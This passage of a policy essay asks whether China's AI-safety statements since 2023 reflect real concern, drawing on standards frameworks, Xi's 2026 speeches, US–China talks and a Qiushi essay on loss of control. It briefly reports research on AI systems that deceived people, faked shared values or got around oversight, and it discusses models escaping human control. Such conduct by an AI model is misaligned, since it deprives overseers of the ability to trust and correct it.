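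Singer and colleagues think the experts are genuinely worried and that the government probably backed them mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions. That is close to Sheehan's explanation for the Bletchley signature. The association is some evidence against the reading that China recast AI safety as an argument for UN control, because it showed that China was willing to discuss frontier AI outside the UN. A government that used safety only as such an argument would have had less reason to join a group of institutes that Britain and the United States had started.

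The frameworks published by China's standards committee, TC260, are better evidence of official concern at home. The first came out in September 2024. According to Sheehan and Singer, its purpose was to implement the Initiative, so the 2023 text did lead to something. The second, Framework 2.0, followed in September 2025. It covers nearly thirty risks, still including forbidden content, and pairs risks with technical countermeasures:

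- For loss of control, the drafters want people to keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system's operation. They suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, which resembles the stop button Zhang Jun requested at the Security Council in 2023.
- They warn that terrorists might obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI, and want developers to keep sensitive material of this kind out of training data.
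- They say that open models will make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Initiative had called for open-source release without any exception. The drafters' remedy, however, is only to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

The Cyberspace Administration, which oversees TC260, guided work on the framework. A more powerful agency than the science ministry had now endorsed a document on AI escaping control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote a Chinese explanation of the framework, said that it had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

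The framework seems to have been meant mainly for a domestic audience rather than for diplomacy. Sheehan and Singer reached that conclusion even though TC260 released an official English translation and the drafters call for international cooperation. TC260 published the framework during China's annual cybersecurity week, and ten days later it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. At the UN that month, China instead promoted a plan for spreading AI through other countries' economies.

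A third version appeared in September 2026. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the organisation AI Safety Connect, said it explicitly named loss of control and malicious users among the risks. He was speaking to a Shanghai outlet during an official forum in China, and the interview's headline was about what to do if AI had a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity (The Paper's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026)). Miailhe was a foreign visitor, so his remarks don't commit the Chinese government to anything, but the interview shows that the Chinese press was free to discuss the subject.

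Officials have also begun to regulate AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) describes the rules as a way to secure users' authority over what an agent does. They address autonomy more directly than anything from 2023, but a user's right to approve an agent's purchases falls far short of the ability to stop a system that resists. The site also reports that the authorities regarded closed American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, as a risk to China's national security, which suggests that Beijing still saw part of the danger as foreign.

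### What Xi said in 2026

Xi met President Trump three times in 2026, and AI became more prominent in the official Chinese accounts as the year went on. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's record of their talks in Beijing on 14 May, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), covers Taiwan, trade, Ukraine and the Korean Peninsula but does not mention AI. Five days later, in answer to a question, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that during the visit the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments. In the remarks quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he mentioned development, better governance and the common welfare, but no particular danger.

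In June, the Party's main newspaper welcomed the dialogue in the commentary that mentioned the UN resolutions. The writer said cooperation would help both countries deal with AI's risks, without naming any, then turned to chip controls and limits on investment and cloud computing. The writer said China would defend its right to development "in the face of suppression and containment".

Xi gave his fullest public statement on 17 July, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The second of the four points in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026) was about risk. He said that AI should be a "trusted tool for humanity" and that its "inherent and secondary risks" deserved serious attention. To prevent misuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control", he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

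Xi had left the human-control clause out of his October 2023 speech, but he later used it in a speech devoted to AI. He also brought back early warning, which the Initiative had dropped. The later speech gave the clause more authority than it had ever had.

Xi did not explain what would happen if control of AI failed, and his next sentence called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", Beijing's usual complaint about American restrictions. His new promises all concerned access: 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with six regional organisations, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He compared AI to a "fine steed" that should gallop "with both speed and stability", whereas Zhang Jun had feared in 2023 that it could become a runaway wild horse.

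The two governments went further in September, during Xi's state visit to the United States, when they agreed on talks about AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). The channel is a modest step, but it is useful only if something might go wrong. Two days later Guo called the UN the "main channel" for global governance and presented the talks with Washington as one part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

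In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The Initiative had stressed respect for national differences, and rules that apply everywhere leave less room for them. Wang's phrase may therefore reflect a real shift, or he may simply have wanted to be agreeable to American visitors.

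Xi met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen coordination "to guard against safety risks" of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report covers this in one sentence, between telecommunications fraud and Taiwan. Xi did not add a complaint about chips, although he asked the two sides to address each other's economic concerns.

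American officials claimed more about these meetings than the Chinese reports did. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said after the September visit that the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but Xinhua's report kept the usual term. After Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. Xinhua's account of that meeting mentions neither agreement. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the American remarks with the much shorter Chinese record. The Chinese texts are the safer guide to what Beijing was ready to say in its own name, which was that both countries should keep AI under human control.

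Even so, 2026 provides the best evidence so far for the third mark of acceptance, putting the threat above rivalry. Washington imposed new curbs on AI chips around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), and Xi still asked for cooperation on safety. He was also raising human control of AI directly with the United States, whereas in 2023 a Chinese vice minister had shared a stage with the American commerce secretary at Bletchley, a conference hosted by Britain.

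Beijing could still try to use the talks as leverage. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, advised Washington to walk away if Chinese officials offered to do more on safety only in return for more chips, because a government that did safety work as a half-hearted concession would not do it well. He did not report that anyone had made such an offer.

### The warning in the Party's journal

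Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published the starkest statement on AI in any authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), is signed Qing Yuan. After discussing deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, and autonomous weapons, the writer called it "more alarming" that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The writer warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differed from what people expected and might even threaten human survival (威胁人类生存), and that no country could deal with such risks alone.

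The essay makes essentially the same argument as the people who gave the 2023 warnings, including the point about conflicting goals. It meets the first two marks because it says that humanity is in danger and that the danger is loss of control. According to jacquesthibs, who also reports some doubts about it, Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, which would make the passage less technical. Others may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

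The looser translation makes little difference, since the sentence still ends with a threat to human survival. The doubt about authority matters more, because an essay in Qiushi carries less weight than a speech by Xi, and Xi had not given so strong a warning. Still, the editors evidently did not regret the passage, since the journal's website republished the first part of the essay, including the warning, on 27 November under the title *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?").

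The full essay also recasts the issue. The writer accused "individual countries" of imposing round after round of export controls, forming small circles outside the UN and widening the gap between North and South. The writer said this had eroded trust between the major powers and held up joint risk assessment and control of military AI. The writer also repeated Xi's July passages on human control and on overstretching national security, and defended each country's right to choose how it governs AI.

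Its proposals are oddly mild for the danger it describes. Because full agreement is out of reach for now, the writer would start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust. Negotiators often begin with easier subjects, but a shared weather-warning system would not stop a model from escaping human control. Someone who thought models were already showing signs of doing so might be expected to start with something more closely related to that risk.

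### Whether any of this limits China's own development

The fourth mark, accepting limits on one's own development, was the hardest in 2023 and remains so.

| Item | Main subject or danger | Limit on Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| UN resolution, July 2024 | Capacity-building for poorer countries | None |
| Party decision, July 2024 | Oversight of AI safety | None directly; orders a system that could impose some |
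| Safety and Development Association, 2025 | Catastrophic risks from frontier AI | None; it has no power over companies |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Infrastructure, standards, safety cooperation | None that Basu reports |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Some thirty risks, including loss of control and weapons | Shutdown controls and filtered training data, as advice |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | "Inherent and secondary risks" | A principle of human control, with no threshold |
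| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Accidents and other incidents | None |
| Qiushi essay, November 2026 | Threat to human survival | Safety "red lines" that it does not define |

Of China's later actions, Framework 2.0 comes closest to matching the 2023 statements. A developer who followed it would lose some training data and have to build in a way to shut a system down. The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese officials to turn such guidance into enforceable standards much faster than American officials would. They also judge that China still gives development more weight than risk, "in both rhetoric and practice".

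The Qiushi writer's red lines might one day limit development. But in the same sentence the writer asks governments to leave "reasonable" room for industry to experiment, and nowhere in the essay does the writer call for a slowdown.

Beijing rejected American calls to slow AI development in September 2026. BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*, a short summary of a Guardian report, says the Foreign Ministry thought American warnings about rapid development would only disrupt global governance. Analysts at the research firm Omdia believed that Beijing saw the calls as an attempt to secure an American advantage. In 2023 Drexel had imagined the reverse, with China using safety rules to slow the Americans down.

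The refusal is fairly good evidence that Beijing did not fear AI more than it feared the United States. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing would reject a limit binding both sides. Miailhe told The Paper that if one country refuses constraints, others have little reason to slow down alone, and that the two leading powers would have to agree on what neither should do. In July, Sheehan thought binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably not possible for now, and he attributed this to the rivalry rather than to Chinese attitudes alone.

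China could act at home without any such agreement. Its regulators can already refuse a model a licence, and according to Sheehan they have built the world's most extensive AI rules in four years without dramatically slowing innovation. Chinese developers talk openly of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". The Qiushi writer feared that this process could threaten human survival. A government that shared the fear would want to know what these companies were doing before they succeeded, and would probably set conditions on it.

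Chinese AI companies' expectations may partly explain why the threat has not seemed urgent. One observer, jacquesthibs, has the impression that these companies now take human-level AI seriously but think much less about systems far beyond it. If that is right, it would help explain how a Party journal could print a warning about survival while the industry carried on as before.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

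On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes China. The compact would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, for countries to report incidents and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Beijing does not seem to have responded publicly by 5 December, but five days is too short for its silence to mean much.

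Two of the three requests should be easy for China to meet. Xi had asked Trump to help keep AI under human control eleven days earlier, and China had already agreed on an incident channel with Washington. The third, independent checks, would be harder. If foreigners did the checking, Chinese laboratories would have to open their models to them, as the Bletchley testing plan might have required if Britain had included China. If each country could appoint its own checkers, Beijing could point to the tests it already runs.

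China's relations with Britain may also affect whether its actions match its 2023 statements. On 4 November the Foreign Ministry accused Britain of using hacking allegations "as a pretext to curb China's AI development", after Britain's cyber security agency forecast that China would routinely use AI for hacking by 2028. Spokeswoman Mao Ning said using the allegations this way hurt Britain's credibility on AI governance and that the UN should write the rules, according to Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026). China had also complained about Britain before the Bletchley summit, but it still attended and signed the Declaration. The Compact will be a better test than the Declaration if it contains burdensome checks and Britain lets China help write them.

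### Why later concern does not settle what Beijing believed in 2023

The Qiushi essay may not reflect what China thought when it signed the Bletchley Declaration, because AI changed a great deal in between. In 2023 Chinese models were well behind American ones, and loss of control was largely a forecast. Singer and colleagues say that the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that Chinese models could compete globally. They also cite evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI of AI systems that deceived people, pretended to share human values or got around oversight. The Qiushi essay also relies on recent events, including attacks on city utilities in 2026. Officials who thought the warnings far-fetched in 2023 could have changed their minds by 2026 because of these developments.

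The political incentives also changed. Basu recounts that at the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, treated safety concerns as a hindrance to winning the AI race. China could then look responsible by comparison with almost no effort. In 2026 the American president began to talk about superintelligence and guardrails, which gave a Chinese leader who wanted stable relations a reason to talk about them too. Either change could have led China to make more statements on safety even if its beliefs had stayed the same.

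China's campaign for access to AI, including its resolution on capacity-building and its new organisation in Shanghai, does not prove that its safety language in 2023 was insincere. A government can want both safety and access, and can want one of them more as its power grows.

The 2026 Qiushi essay, which is about models escaping human constraints, repeats the Initiative's human-control clause word for word in Chinese. In 2021 the same clause appeared beside a customer's right to stop using an AI service. Because the clause has been used in both contexts, its presence in the Initiative cannot show that the drafters were already thinking about models escaping human control.

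The language about human survival was new, at least in such an authoritative source. Chinese scientists were already using it in 2023, but the government left it out of the Initiative. A Party journal printed it three years later, so the omission was not due to a permanent taboo. In 2023 the leadership may have been unconvinced, or it may still have been undecided. Either is somewhat more likely than that it fully shared the scientists' fear and chose not to say so.
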